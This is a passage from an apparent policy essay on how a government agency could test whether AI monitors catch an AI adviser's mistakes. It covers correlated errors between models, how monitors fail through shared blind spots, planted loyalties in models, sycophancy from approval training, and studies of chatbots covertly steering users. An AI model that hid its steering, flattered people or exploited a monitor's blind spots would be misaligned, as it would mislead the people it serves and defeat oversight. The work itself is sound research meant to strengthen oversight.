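Now suppose that old deeds cause trouble all over the country, and that 400 of the agency's 1,000 bad briefs contain a misread deed. The monitor shares this blind spot and catches only 5% of these briefs, but it still catches 90% of the other 600. It therefore flags 20 plus 540, or 560 bad briefs, instead of the 900 the agency expected. Of the 440 it misses, 380 (86%) contain a misread deed.

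The agency could hardly tell this from its records. Its reviewers, who recognise 80% of the bad briefs they read, would confirm 448. Anyone who trusted the two tested rates would calculate from this that the adviser had written about 622 bad briefs and that the monitor had missed 62. The adviser would seem to have improved, but the monitor would have missed seven times as many bad briefs as estimated.

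The obvious remedy is a second monitor. Suppose the agency chooses one from the same family (a related model from the same developer) with the same two detection rates. Each monitor alone misses 44% of bad briefs, so if they failed independently, both would miss 194 of the 1,000 (0.44 × 0.44). Instead, both miss 367, made up of 361 deed cases (0.95 × 0.95 × 400) and 6 others. The second monitor adds 73 bad briefs to the 560 that the first catches, and only 19 of those 73 involve deeds.

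With these figures, the formula gives a correlation of 0.70 between the two monitors on bad briefs. All of the correlation comes from the deeds, because the calculation assumes that the monitors miss cases independently within each group. The committee could tell from an r of 0.70 that the second monitor was adding little, but it would need a breakdown by type of case to see why.

Adding more monitors of the same kind wouldn't help much either. *The Six Sigma Agent* calculates that 11 agents voting together, each wrong 5% of the time, would fail only 3.4 times in a million even if their errors had a correlation of about 0.99. This looks like a mistake, because the paper's own bound allows a failure rate of nearly 5% at that correlation.

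### How alike real models' mistakes are

Two accurate models will agree most of the time because both are usually right. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will agree on at least 81% of questions. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a similarity score that removes this effect. The score is 0 when two models agree as often as independent models with the same accuracies would, and it rises as they make more of the same mistakes. Two different wrong answers count as a disagreement.

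Goel and colleagues then used nine models to judge 39 models' written answers to exam questions. The judges had no answer key and marked each answer right or wrong from their own knowledge. They gave higher marks to models that resembled them. The correlation between marks and similarity averaged 0.84, partly because the models that resembled the judges were also more accurate. With accuracy held constant, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges. The judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers right and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the smaller Qwen model had scored lower on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41%, compared with 51% for the Llama model).

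Using a different model as the monitor is therefore not enough. The problem also doesn't seem to fade as models improve. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes, and harder questions explained little of the trend. They acknowledge that they found associations rather than causes, and that they had to measure similarity with multiple-choice questions.

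*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% if the models had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another, with 349 models, it was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. More accurate models again agreed more often when both were wrong. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although there was no publicly stated connection between them. An agency could buy both in good faith as separate monitors and, in effect, have only one.

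Kim and colleagues also found that a judge marks a wrong answer right when it would have given the same answer itself, so it overrates models weaker than itself, and that it marks down correct answers to questions it would have got wrong. A monitor that knows less than the adviser will therefore flag some of the adviser's correct answers.

For the third study, *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were already known. A model's error on each question was its probability minus the outcome (1 for "yes", 0 for "no"). The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and 0.78 after Spiro removed 154 questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro concludes that the three models amount to about 1.3 independent forecasters.

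That correlation overstates how alike the models' reasoning is, because every forecaster's error is calculated from the same outcome. If half the questions resolve to "yes", two forecasters who know nothing and guess independently will have errors that correlate at about 0.86, assuming their guesses average 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points. Spiro contrasts 0.77 with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters, but takes the human range from earlier literature, so the two may not be comparable. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by between 7 and 14 percentage points, which is better evidence of a common bias.

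### Which numbers fit the formula

None of these headline figures can serve as r, which must be a correlation between right-or-wrong scores. Goel and colleagues' 0.84 relates judges' marks to a similarity score, which is itself a different measure from r. Spiro's 0.77 concerns the size of errors in probabilities. Kim and colleagues' 60% isn't a correlation, but it can be used in the step after the formula. If both systems are wrong in 5.5% of cases and give the same wrong answer in 60% of those, errors pass unnoticed in 3.3% of all cases, which is a third of the adviser's errors.

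Several studies from 2026 report the right kind of number, and for more recent models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better response in each of 400 pairs. The three judges were right 91% to 93% of the time, and their errors correlated at 0.56. With an error rate of 8% each, the formula predicts that two such judges share 60% of their errors and fail together 7.4 times as often as independent judges would. In the study, they failed together 7.7 times as often.

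Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of the 1,000 items, the majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, compared 15 models on exam questions and found correlations of 0.53 between models in the same family and 0.46 between models in different families.

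The table applies these correlations to an adviser and a monitor that are each wrong 10% of the time.

| Measured between | r | Adviser's errors that the monitor shares |
|---|---|---|
| Independent systems, for comparison | 0 | 10% |
| Nine judges from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 45% |
| Models from different families (Chen) | 0.46 | 51% |
| Models from the same family (Chen) | 0.53 | 58% |
| Three leading models of 2026 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 60% |

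Chen also reports a correlation of 0.78, which doesn't belong in the table because it is a latent correlation. A latent correlation estimates how closely two underlying tendencies to err move together, and it is usually higher than the correlation between the errors themselves. The difference is easy to overlook in a supplier's report, since both are called error correlation.

Fewer errors get past a pair of better models, even though their correlation is higher. Hossain and colleagues also tested five small open-weight models, which anyone can download. These were right 66% of the time, with a correlation of 0.20. By the formula, two of them would both be wrong in 16% of cases, compared with under 5% for two of the leading judges. But when the first model was wrong, the second would also be wrong 47% of the time in the weaker pair and 60% in the stronger pair. As models improve, the monitor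 therefore catches a smaller share of the adviser's errors.

Averages can also mislead about a particular pair. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored models on how far their responses deviated from the target on 62 tasks. The average correlation among eight of the models was 0.90, but the correlation between Claude and Gemini was only 0.12. Spiro measured 0.74 between older versions of those two on forecasting. The two numbers measure different things, and neither can go into the formula, but an agency would draw opposite conclusions about the pair depending on which one it relied on.

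### Why two systems go wrong together

The simplest cause of shared mistakes is that the adviser and the monitor are the same model with different instructions. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models estimated unknown quantities, and the errors in two answers from the same model correlated at 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from different models. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) likewise found that asking the same model again produces nearly the same judgement. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) separates shared error into two layers. Mixing models removes the layer that is specific to one model, but not the layer that comes from some cases being hard for every model.

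Sharing a developer seems to make little difference to whether two models make the same mistakes. Chen found a gap between same-family and cross-family correlations of 0.07 on easier questions and 0.02 on harder ones. Hossain and colleagues found correlations of 0.40 between Gemini models and 0.42 between leading models from different companies. The fact that a different company made the monitor is therefore weak evidence that it will catch the adviser's mistakes.

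Overlapping training data is a plausible reason for shared mistakes, since every major developer trains on much of the public internet. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four models whether each of 300 writing systems had each of ten features, and on 172 of the 3,000 questions all four gave the same wrong answer. If most web pages about old deeds describe the law of one region, models from every company may apply that law everywhere. But researchers can seldom inspect the training data of commercial models, so this explanation is hard to test.

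Some correlated errors come from shared inputs rather than from how the models were built. The monitor usually reads the same file as the adviser. If a scanner dropped a page of the survey, or a landlord's letter misdescribes the roof, both systems may reason perfectly and still reach the same wrong conclusion. The studies above would not detect this, because the questions in a test are complete and accurate.

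Shared instructions can also lead the monitor and the adviser to make the same mistakes. If the agency copies a paragraph calling leaking roofs minor into both sets of instructions, the monitor will approve the briefs that the paragraph spoiled. Research on prompt wording gives mixed results. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, different versions of the prompt accounted for up to 11% of the variation in errors in six models, but Hossain and colleagues found on one dataset that sharing a prompt style made no difference. A shared false statement would probably matter far more than a shared style.

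A more worrying common cause is a planted loyalty, where someone has trained a model to favour a particular person or organisation. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), describes an experiment in which researchers hid a goal in a model and asked teams of auditors to find it. Only auditors with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. A team that could only ask the model questions failed, and most outside auditors have no more access than that. If an adviser and its monitor came from the same tampered model, the monitor might clear every brief that served the loyalty. Systems might also coordinate deliberately to hide errors, but none of the causes above requires them to do so.

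Governments make shared causes of error more likely by buying from the same few suppliers. In August 2025 the US General Services Administration signed agreements for ChatGPT Enterprise, Claude and Gemini, and FAI notes that offices in every branch now use the same handful of models. That includes congressional offices, which would do the overseeing. FAI proposes that Congress set up an evaluator outside the executive branch, perhaps within the Government Accountability Office, because the executive has the means and a motive to shape the models it tests. The evaluator would still need to avoid using the same models for its own checks.

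An overseer also has to know which models are in use. The British Ministry of Defence does not centrally track AI use in its policy documents and leaves individual staff to verify AI output, according to a freedom of information response reported in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026). A staff member there might check one assistant's summary by asking another assistant that runs on the same model, and nobody would have a record showing this.

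### Is checking easier than advising?

Someone who trusts AI monitors could reply that none of this matters much because checking advice is easier than giving it. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that AI oversight has shown promise where a solution is easier to validate than to produce. The formula partly supports the reply, because the two systems can't both be wrong more often than the monitor is. If the adviser errs in 10% of cases and the monitor in only 1%, the monitor shares at most a tenth of the adviser's errors, however high the correlation.

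The reply is clearly right for some faults. Deciding which of 40 documents matter to an application takes judgement, but checking that the $8,000 in the brief matches the builder's quotation takes almost none. The reply fails for the deeds, because the monitor can only check the adviser's reading of a deed by reading the deed itself, which is the same difficult task the adviser got wrong. A monitor could be excellent on average and still be nearly useless in the cases where the adviser most needs checking.

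There is some evidence that models are poor at noticing their own mistakes. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) examined 2,017 reasoning errors that four open-weight models made on mathematics problems. The models stated their confidence as they worked, but this confidence barely distinguished wrong steps from sound ones. At the first mistake, average confidence was still between 95% and 99.9%. However, the models could often recover when Theron inserted an expression of doubt.

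This is evidence against asking an adviser to report its own uncertainty. It is weaker evidence about a separate monitor that reads a finished brief alongside the file, and the four models were small. The recovery is mildly encouraging for patrols because it implies that even a crude flag may help an adviser repair a brief, if something other than the adviser raises it.

### How to test a pair

An agency needs a set of cases with answers it can trust. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small trusted set to estimate how accurate judges are and which mistakes they share. For the housing agency, this could be 500 real files that people have decided without seeing the adviser's brief or the monitor's verdict. A random 500 would contain only about five bad briefs, so the agency should choose difficult files. The error rates it finds will then be higher than in ordinary work. With two people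 reading each file at $50 per reading, the set would cost $50,000. Using one reader per file would be cheaper but would miss a fifth of the errors.

The monitor should then do the adviser's job, reading each file and writing its own recommendation without seeing the brief. Suppose the adviser and the monitor each get 50 of the 500 files wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be expected to be wrong on 5 files. If both are wrong on 27, r is about 0.49. The staff should next compare the wrong answers. If the two gave the same wrong answer on 16 of the 27 files, the monitor would probably have approved 16 of the adviser's 50 mistakes, or 32%.

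Some overlap occurs because some files are hard for anyone to judge, such as one with half its pages missing. To allow for this, the agency can group the files by difficulty, shuffle the monitor's errors among files of similar difficulty, and count the overlaps again, repeating the process several thousand times. If shuffling almost never produces as many as 27 overlaps, difficulty alone doesn't explain the result. Kohli ran this kind of test 10,000 times. The shuffled errors had an average correlation of 0.06, compared with 0.39 for the real errors.

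The next step is to test the monitor in its actual role, reviewing finished briefs. It should read bad briefs by the current adviser, and bad briefs on similar cases by a different model and by people. If it catches 90% of other writers' mistakes but 56% of the adviser's, it shares a blind spot with the adviser. The agency should calculate these rates on bad briefs alone, because thousands of sound briefs that everyone approves can make a pair of systems look reliable. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* also estimates correlation on bad items separately from good ones.

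The agency needs to break down the results by type of case, and the variety of cases matters more than the number. A monitor that really caught 90% of deed errors would have only a 1 in 100,000 chance of missing all of five. So five deed cases would be enough to expose a problem that 500 planted omissions would never reveal. The agency can collect types of error from reviewers' corrections, overturned refusals and experienced caseworkers.

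Finally, the agency has to repeat the test whenever either model changes. A supplier may change a model without changing the product's name, so the contract should require notice of each change. The inspectorate should also keep a register of which model version wrote each brief and which version checked it. Without this register, nobody could trace the affected briefs after a blind spot was discovered.

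### What to add to the patrol

If the test shows that the monitor and the adviser make the same mistakes, the agency could add a monitor from another developer, give the existing monitor different information, or assign people to the difficult cases.

Another developer's model is worth trying even though the average gain is small, because pairs of models differ so much. Suppose the agency finds one that catches half the deed errors and 80% of the others. It is worse than the present monitor on ordinary mistakes, but it would flag 238 of the 440 missed briefs, and reviewers would confirm about 190 of those. The same-family monitor is better on ordinary mistakes but would flag only 73, and reviewers would confirm about 58. The agency should therefore choose a second monitor by how well it does on the first one's misses, and give less weight to its overall score.

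Choosing a weaker model for its independence is less promising. In Hossain and colleagues' data, the correlation between leading and open-weight judges was only 0.07. If the adviser were as accurate as the leading judges, an open-weight monitor would share about 45% of its errors, compared with 60% for a leading monitor. But the open-weight monitor would also dispute about a third of the adviser's correct answers, compared with under 4% for a leading monitor. An agency in which 99% of briefs are sound could not follow up that many false positives.

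An agency with three or more systems also can't rely on the correlations between pairs to estimate how often all of them fail together. Chen tested 67 models on a set of mathematics problems, and all of them failed on the same 5.2%, more than twice the 2.3% that the pairwise correlations implied. That estimate rests on only 17 problems, but Chen also proves that groups of models with identical pairwise correlations can differ in how often every member fails. The agency should instead count the test cases that all its systems miss.

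Giving the monitor different information may help more than using a different model. If the monitor received the land registry's own record of who must repair what, it would no longer have to interpret the deed, and checking would be easier than advising. Independent information is also the only remedy for a missing page or a misleading letter, because all models that read the same file will share its faults. A simple program that compares the number of scanned pages with the total on the applicant's list would catch some missing pages without any AI. But independent records often don't exist, and those that do cost money to obtain.

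Human review is probably the best protection against a blind spot that the agency has already identified. If 4,000 applications a year involve old deeds, having reviewers read all of them would cost $200,000. Reviewers usually confirm 80% of errors, so they would confirm 304 of the 380 deed errors that the monitor misses, at about $660 each. Reading every file would cost 25 times as much, so this approach depends on knowing which applications the blind spot affects.

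Human reviewers are not fully independent of the models either. By Kohli's measure, the nine AI judges were worth between 2.2 and 2.5 independent votes and human annotators between 4.0 and 5.8, which is much better but still shows some shared error. Spiro found that before ChatGPT, human forecasters overestimated "yes" outcomes in much the same subject areas as the models, with a correlation of 0.87, though across only five areas. The models may have learned these habits from what people wrote. A reviewer trained on the same misleading guidance about deeds would clear the same briefs, so the agency should test its reviewers on the trusted cases too. Reviewers should also decide each case before they see the brief, because they may otherwise adopt the adviser's mistake.

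## Checking whether affected people could notice a harm

In the last example, the monitor misses 440 of the agency's 1,000 bad briefs. That would matter less if applicants reported the harm themselves, as McCubbins and Schwartz assumed harmed people do. An overseer can test this assumption before relying on it by working out what has to happen for a bad brief to lead to a complaint that somebody acts on.

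### From a harm to an alarm

An affected person has to notice the harm, trace it to the advice, complain, and get a hearing from somebody with the power to act. The chance of an alarm is the product of the probabilities of these four steps. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that out of 1,000 people harmed by bad briefs, 200 notice the harm, 100 trace it to the brief, 30 complain, and the agency takes 15 of the complaints seriously. The chance of an alarm is then 1.5%.

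*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) divides the path from injury to complaint into naming, blaming and claiming. People name an experience when they recognise it as an injury, blame when they hold someone responsible, and claim when they ask for a remedy. Shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation long took it for granted that ten years of the job would leave them short of breath. Asbestosis became grounds for compensation only once they saw it as a problem. An applicant who expects agencies to refuse people may likewise take a bad refusal for granted.

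Felstiner and colleagues thought that naming might matter more than any later step, and worried that reformers were focusing too much on the later steps. Waiving court fees, for instance, helps people who already know they have a grievance. In the invented agency, even if everyone who noticed a harm traced it, complained and got a hearing, 800 of the 1,000 bad briefs would still raise no alarm.

Hospital records offer a real measurement of the whole chain. Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991), in *Relation between malpractice claims and adverse events due to negligence*, compared the records of patients treated in New York State in 1984 with the state's malpractice claims. Of 280 patients injured by negligence, 8 had filed a claim. The weighted rate was 1.5% (95% confidence interval 0 to 3.2%), which is by coincidence the same as in the invented chain. Most of the claims in the sample concerned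 events that did not meet the study's definition of negligence, so claims were also a poor guide to where negligence had occurred. Complaining to a housing agency is much easier than suing a hospital, which should raise the rate of complaints. But an applicant may not know that a brief exists, while a patient knows that a doctor treated them.

The number of alarms is also a poor measure of how often the adviser writes bad briefs. If it wrote twice as many but people noticed half as large a share of the harms, the agency would still receive 15 alarms. An average noticing rate of 20% can also hide large differences between types of error. If people noticed 80% of the harms from 250 of the bad briefs and none from the other 750, the agency would again receive 15 alarms, but three-quarters of the bad briefs could never cause one.

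### Harms that nobody notices

People often recognise bad advice by comparing it with better advice, but an applicant has nothing to compare it with. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) used notes on 617 older people from a London local authority and had a model write a version of each with the person's gender swapped. Four models then summarised both versions. Google's Gemma wrote more about men's physical and mental health than women's, described men's problems more directly, and played down women's needs more often than men's. Meta's Llama 3 showed no difference.

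People receive care services according to need, so a woman could get less help because of such a summary. To notice, she would have to see what Gemma would have written about a man with the same conditions. Rickman did not measure whether anyone's care changed, and Gemma and Llama 3 date from 2024. An overseer could still use the method. The housing agency, for example, could swap the names, sexes or neighbourhoods in several hundred files and compare the resulting briefs.

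Some harms are spread too thinly for the people affected to notice. Suppose the adviser recommends refusing 51% of applicants from one region and 50% of equally deserving applicants elsewhere. If the region sends 40,000 applications a year, about 400 families lose a grant because of the gap, and none of them can tell that they are among the 400. To have an 80% chance of detecting this gap at the usual 5% significance level, someone would have to compare about 39,000 cases from the region with as many from elsewhere. The agency has enough files to make that comparison, but an applicant has only their own.

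Other people welcome the mistake and so have no reason to object. For example, an applicant might receive a grant to repair a sound roof, or an official who hoped to refuse an application might receive a brief full of reasons to refuse it.

Finally, the person harmed may not have been involved in the decision. If the scheme's budget is fixed, a grant paid in error leaves less for families further down the list, who receive a letter saying truthfully that the money has run out. A tenant may never learn that the landlord applied for a grant and was refused.

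### Why an agent judged by complaints gives way

When people complain only about mistakes that hurt them, they also change how the agent behaves. *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (Prendergast, 2003) models this with a bureaucrat who decides whether a client should receive a benefit, such as a medical procedure. The client deserves the benefit in half of all cases and knows whether they deserve it. The bureaucrat's evidence is right with probability *q*. Because the client wants the benefit either way, they complain about a wrongful refusal but never about a benefit granted by mistake. The bureaucrat's superior can investigate, which always reveals the truth, and imposes a penalty *D* for a mistake.

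Suppose the evidence points to refusal. A bureaucrat who refuses will be wrong with probability 1 − q, and the client will then complain. If the superior investigates a share *c* of complaints, the expected penalty is (1 − q)cD. A bureaucrat who gives in hears no complaint, and pays a penalty only if the evidence was right and the superior happens to check. If the superior checks a share *s* of approvals, the expected penalty is qsD. Refusing honestly is therefore the safer choice only if

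(1 − q)c ≤ qs

Suppose a bureaucrat's evidence is right 90% of the time, and a superior investigates every complaint but only 2% of approvals. Refusing carries an expected penalty of 0.1D and giving in only 0.018D, so the bureaucrat gives in. To prevent this, the superior would have to check at least 11% of approvals. If the evidence were right only 60% of the time, the figure would be 67%.

Checking that many approvals is expensive, so in Prendergast's model the superior also protects the bureaucrat by ignoring some valid complaints. In a version where the cost of investigating rises with the square of its probability and the evidence is right 60% of the time, the equations imply that the superior should investigate 79% of complaints and 53% of approvals. Without the temptation to give in, the best rates would be 100% and 40%. The superior may also delay decisions to let the bureaucrat become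 more certain. Bureaucracies are often criticized for ignoring complaints and delaying decisions, but in this model both result from a sensible attempt to get honest refusals.

Prendergast also describes how the Los Angeles Police Department began to take all complaints against officers more seriously in 1998. It then suspended or dismissed over 10% of its officers, compared with under 0.05% a year before. By 2001 narcotics arrests had fallen by about half. The timing fits the model, but other causes may have contributed, and some of the missing arrests may have been ones officers should not have made.

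Prendergast acknowledges that the model fits best where the people who lose out when someone wrongly receives a benefit do not know about it or are too poorly organised to object. This is true of families further down the list for housing grants. If the agency judged its officials by complaints, they would learn to approve doubtful applications, so complaints would fall while the grant money ran out sooner.

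### An adviser trained on approval

Training can put the same pressure on the adviser, with the official in the client's place. Developers commonly collect people's judgements of which responses are better, train a preference model to predict them, and reward the assistant for responses that score well. If officials mark down advice they dislike but never mark down mistaken advice they like, training will favour agreement. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update because it had made ChatGPT too flattering.

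Raw approval ratings are a worse signal than the complaints in Prendergast's model. Clients in that model know the truth and complain only when the bureaucrat has made a mistake. An official who relies on a brief often doesn't know the truth, and may give correct advice a low rating because it is unwelcome. In the model, a superior also investigates before imposing a penalty, whereas a rating can influence training without anyone checking the answer.

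*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied what users approve of in practice. It looked for conversations that could disempower users by leaving them with false beliefs, replacing their moral judgement, or taking over decisions that depend on their values. Severe potential for disempowerment was rare in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The most common kind, severe potential for false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of them.

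To measure approval, Sharma and colleagues used a separate set of over 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, for all three kinds. Ratings were also above average when a user seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when users had acted, or judged someone, against their own values. This difference is partly due to the method, since the researchers often identified cases of users going against their values by their expressions of regret. It still suggests that users rate conversations lower when they recognise a harm and can rate them higher than average when they don't.

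Volunteers gave these ratings to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. The problem was concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to disempower users, compared with under 1% of those about software development, and a grant application is unlike either kind.

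Modern training also uses material other than raw ratings, including some that developers generate from written principles. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They used 360 prompts designed to elicit responses that disempower the user. Choosing the response that the model scored highest, from up to 32 per prompt, did not much change how common disempowering responses were. The model had largely lost the preference for pleasing answers found in raw ratings, but it did not favour better answers either. An agency that used officials' star ratings to choose between versions of its adviser would reintroduce the preference for pleasing answers.

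The strongest evidence against worrying about flattery comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), in which 1,500 people received AI advice across 30 kinds of decision. On average, the advice moved people away from their initial leanings, contrary to what most of the experts surveyed had predicted. Making the AI more sycophantic weakened this effect, but participants did not prefer the more sycophantic version. An official may therefore decide better with a mildly flattering adviser than with none. That is a good reason to use one, but it doesn't help the overseer find the decisions that flattery made worse.

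### Do people notice when advice steers them?

Only the official is supposed to read every brief, so the official might notice a slant that no applicant could see. In the closest experiment, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search engine, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

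Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any steering and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score in the table is the share of the books they named that were sponsored. Participants who noticed nothing scored zero.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
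| Chatbot showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People chose sponsored books nearly three times as often when a chatbot tried to persuade them as when they used ordinary search. Only 22.3% of those it tried to persuade noticed any steering, and only 14.6% did when it also tried to hide what it was doing. The main difficulty was noticing, since people who did notice could usually say which books the chatbot had favoured (80% of the books they named were sponsored, or 68% when it tried to hide the steering).

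The chatbots seldom needed to lie to steer people toward sponsored books. Success was most closely associated with adding caveats to the other books and describing them flatly, but the experiment did not vary these techniques separately, so it cannot show that they caused the choices. Descriptions of sponsored books were also 67 words longer on average. An adviser could similarly steer an official by giving one option a paragraph and the others a sentence each. A monitor could check for this by counting the words given to each option across thousands of briefs.

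Between 30% and 39% of participants preferred keeping their book to taking a dollar, with no significant difference between the groups. When Salvi and colleagues revealed the steering, this share fell by only about 5 percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion. They take this as a sign that the chatbots had created real conviction. But they had chosen the sponsored books at random, so a steered reader probably got a book about as good as any other and had little to regret, unlike a family that wrongly loses a repair grant.

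The labels made little difference to what people chose. The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant, though the experiment was too small to measure a difference of that size reliably. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings about flattery. Its 2,610 participants discussed a real personal conflict with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. Some saw no warning, while others saw a banner stating that the chatbot was AI, that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or that such agreement had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

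Telling people that the chatbot was AI had no measurable effect. The two stronger warnings lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations and made the chatbot seem less objective. These warnings did not reliably make people less sure they were in the right, or more willing to repair the conflict. The paper's title slightly overstates this result. Ibrahim and colleagues had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 standard deviations would be large enough to matter, but their confidence intervals for how right people felt include reductions of up to 0.20.

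The label could therefore still have a small benefit. People who trust an adviser less might also be more willing to complain, but the experiment didn't measure this. A live warning from a separate monitor about a particular answer might work better than a permanent banner. But an overseer shouldn't assume that officials have allowed for an adviser's slant just because they saw a label warning of it.

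### Are officials harder to steer?

A minister has staff who can read the relevant documents, rivals with a motive to expose mistakes, and long experience of advisers with an agenda. These could make officials better than book buyers at noticing bad advice, but there is little direct evidence on whether they do.

Experiments on other subjects suggest that the difference between political elites and ordinary citizens may be modest. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected experiments run on both groups. Guntermann and Lenz report in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer* that the effects differed significantly in only 19 of 162 comparisons, and that this result held in many of their checks. A lack of significant differences doesn't prove that elites and citizens are the same, and these experiments did not test slanted AI advice, but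 they are still a reason to take the consumer results seriously.

Experience with bad algorithms may help people notice harm. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* describes experiments on whether people follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. An earlier group of participants did, whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert. A later group of 1,345 civil servants, tested shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, did not. In that scandal, authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and the researchers suggest that it had made the civil servants more alert. If so, officials can learn from a scandal to notice the kind of harm it exposed, but this may do little to help them notice a fault that has never caused a scandal.

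In interviews for *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025), many professionals also said they put their own expertise first, and one described AI recommendations as "just another piece of information". They may be right, but most of the book buyers also believed that nobody had steered them.

Suspicion can protect people from bad advice, but it can also make them reject good advice. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports that a model persuades people less when it seems politically biased. The model in that experiment was arguing for the consensus among academic economists, so people who resisted it were resisting expert opinion. Officials can allow for a lobbyist's bias because they know who pays the lobbyist. It is harder to allow for the bias of an adviser that leans towards whatever its reader already thinks, because that bias changes with the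 reader and looks like good judgement.

Staff would help most if they read the file independently. Suppose an official and two assistants each have the same 22.3% chance of noticing a slant as the book buyers did. If their chances are independent, at least one will notice in 53% of cases. But if all three read only the brief, they will tend to miss the same things. Rivals usually see the decision and the reasons given for it, but may never see the brief.

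Ministers making prominent, contested decisions probably notice more than consumers do, but most of the housing agency's officials make routine decisions. An official who decides 40 applications a day has no staff and no rivals. The official also has less at stake than a book buyer, who bears the result of a bad purchase, whereas the applicant bears the harm when a grant is wrongly refused. For routine decisions, an overseer should not expect officials to notice more than the book buyers did.

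### How an agency could find out

An ordinary survey of applicants would not measure how much harm goes unnoticed. Fitzgerald and Dickins point out in *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts* that researchers who ask about grievances cannot record injuries that people never perceived. The housing agency can do better because its patrol identifies some of the people harmed. In the last example, reviewers confirmed 448 bad briefs. Before telling the affected applicants about the error, inspectors could ask them how they thought the agency had handled their application. If 90 of them described the problem, the noticing rate for such errors would be about 20%.

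Asking people about a harm can make them perceive one. Felstiner and colleagues warned that questioning shipyard workers about their symptoms could change how ill they felt. Inspectors should therefore start with an open question, and ask the same question of applicants whose briefs were sound. If 15% of those applicants also described that kind of problem, most of the 20% would reflect general suspicion, and complaints would do little to help the agency find its mistakes.

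This method covers only the errors that the patrol finds. The monitor usually misses misread deeds, so for those the agency could show volunteers the letters that applicants would receive, half based on a misread deed and half on a correct reading. If volunteers were equally suspicious of both kinds, the agency could not count on complaints to expose that error.

For each type of error, the agency should also record who is harmed and what, if anything, it sends them. It can tell without a survey that families further down the waiting list would not learn that mistaken grants had used up the money, because nothing they receive mentions those grants.

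## Building complaint channels that can be used and believed

An applicant who notices that a brief left out a surveyor's letter still needs a way to complain, and the committee then has to judge whether the complaint is right. Making it easier to complain can make that judgment harder, because a five-minute form brings in people with little to complain about as well as people who would otherwise stay silent. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, modelled that judgment by asking when an overseer can learn from someone who knows more and may be lying.

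### When an overseer can learn from an alarm

In the model, an agency proposes a new policy, and the overseer either accepts it or keeps the status quo. The overseer does not know what the proposal would do, but an informed party does, and tells the overseer that the proposal is "better" or "worse" for the overseer than the status quo. With probability *v*, a verifier then appears and reveals the truth. An informed party who lied receives a penalty *t* only if the verifier appears, so the expected penalty for lying is *t* × *v*. Before deciding, the overseer can also spend resources to inspect the proposal directly, which is a police patrol.

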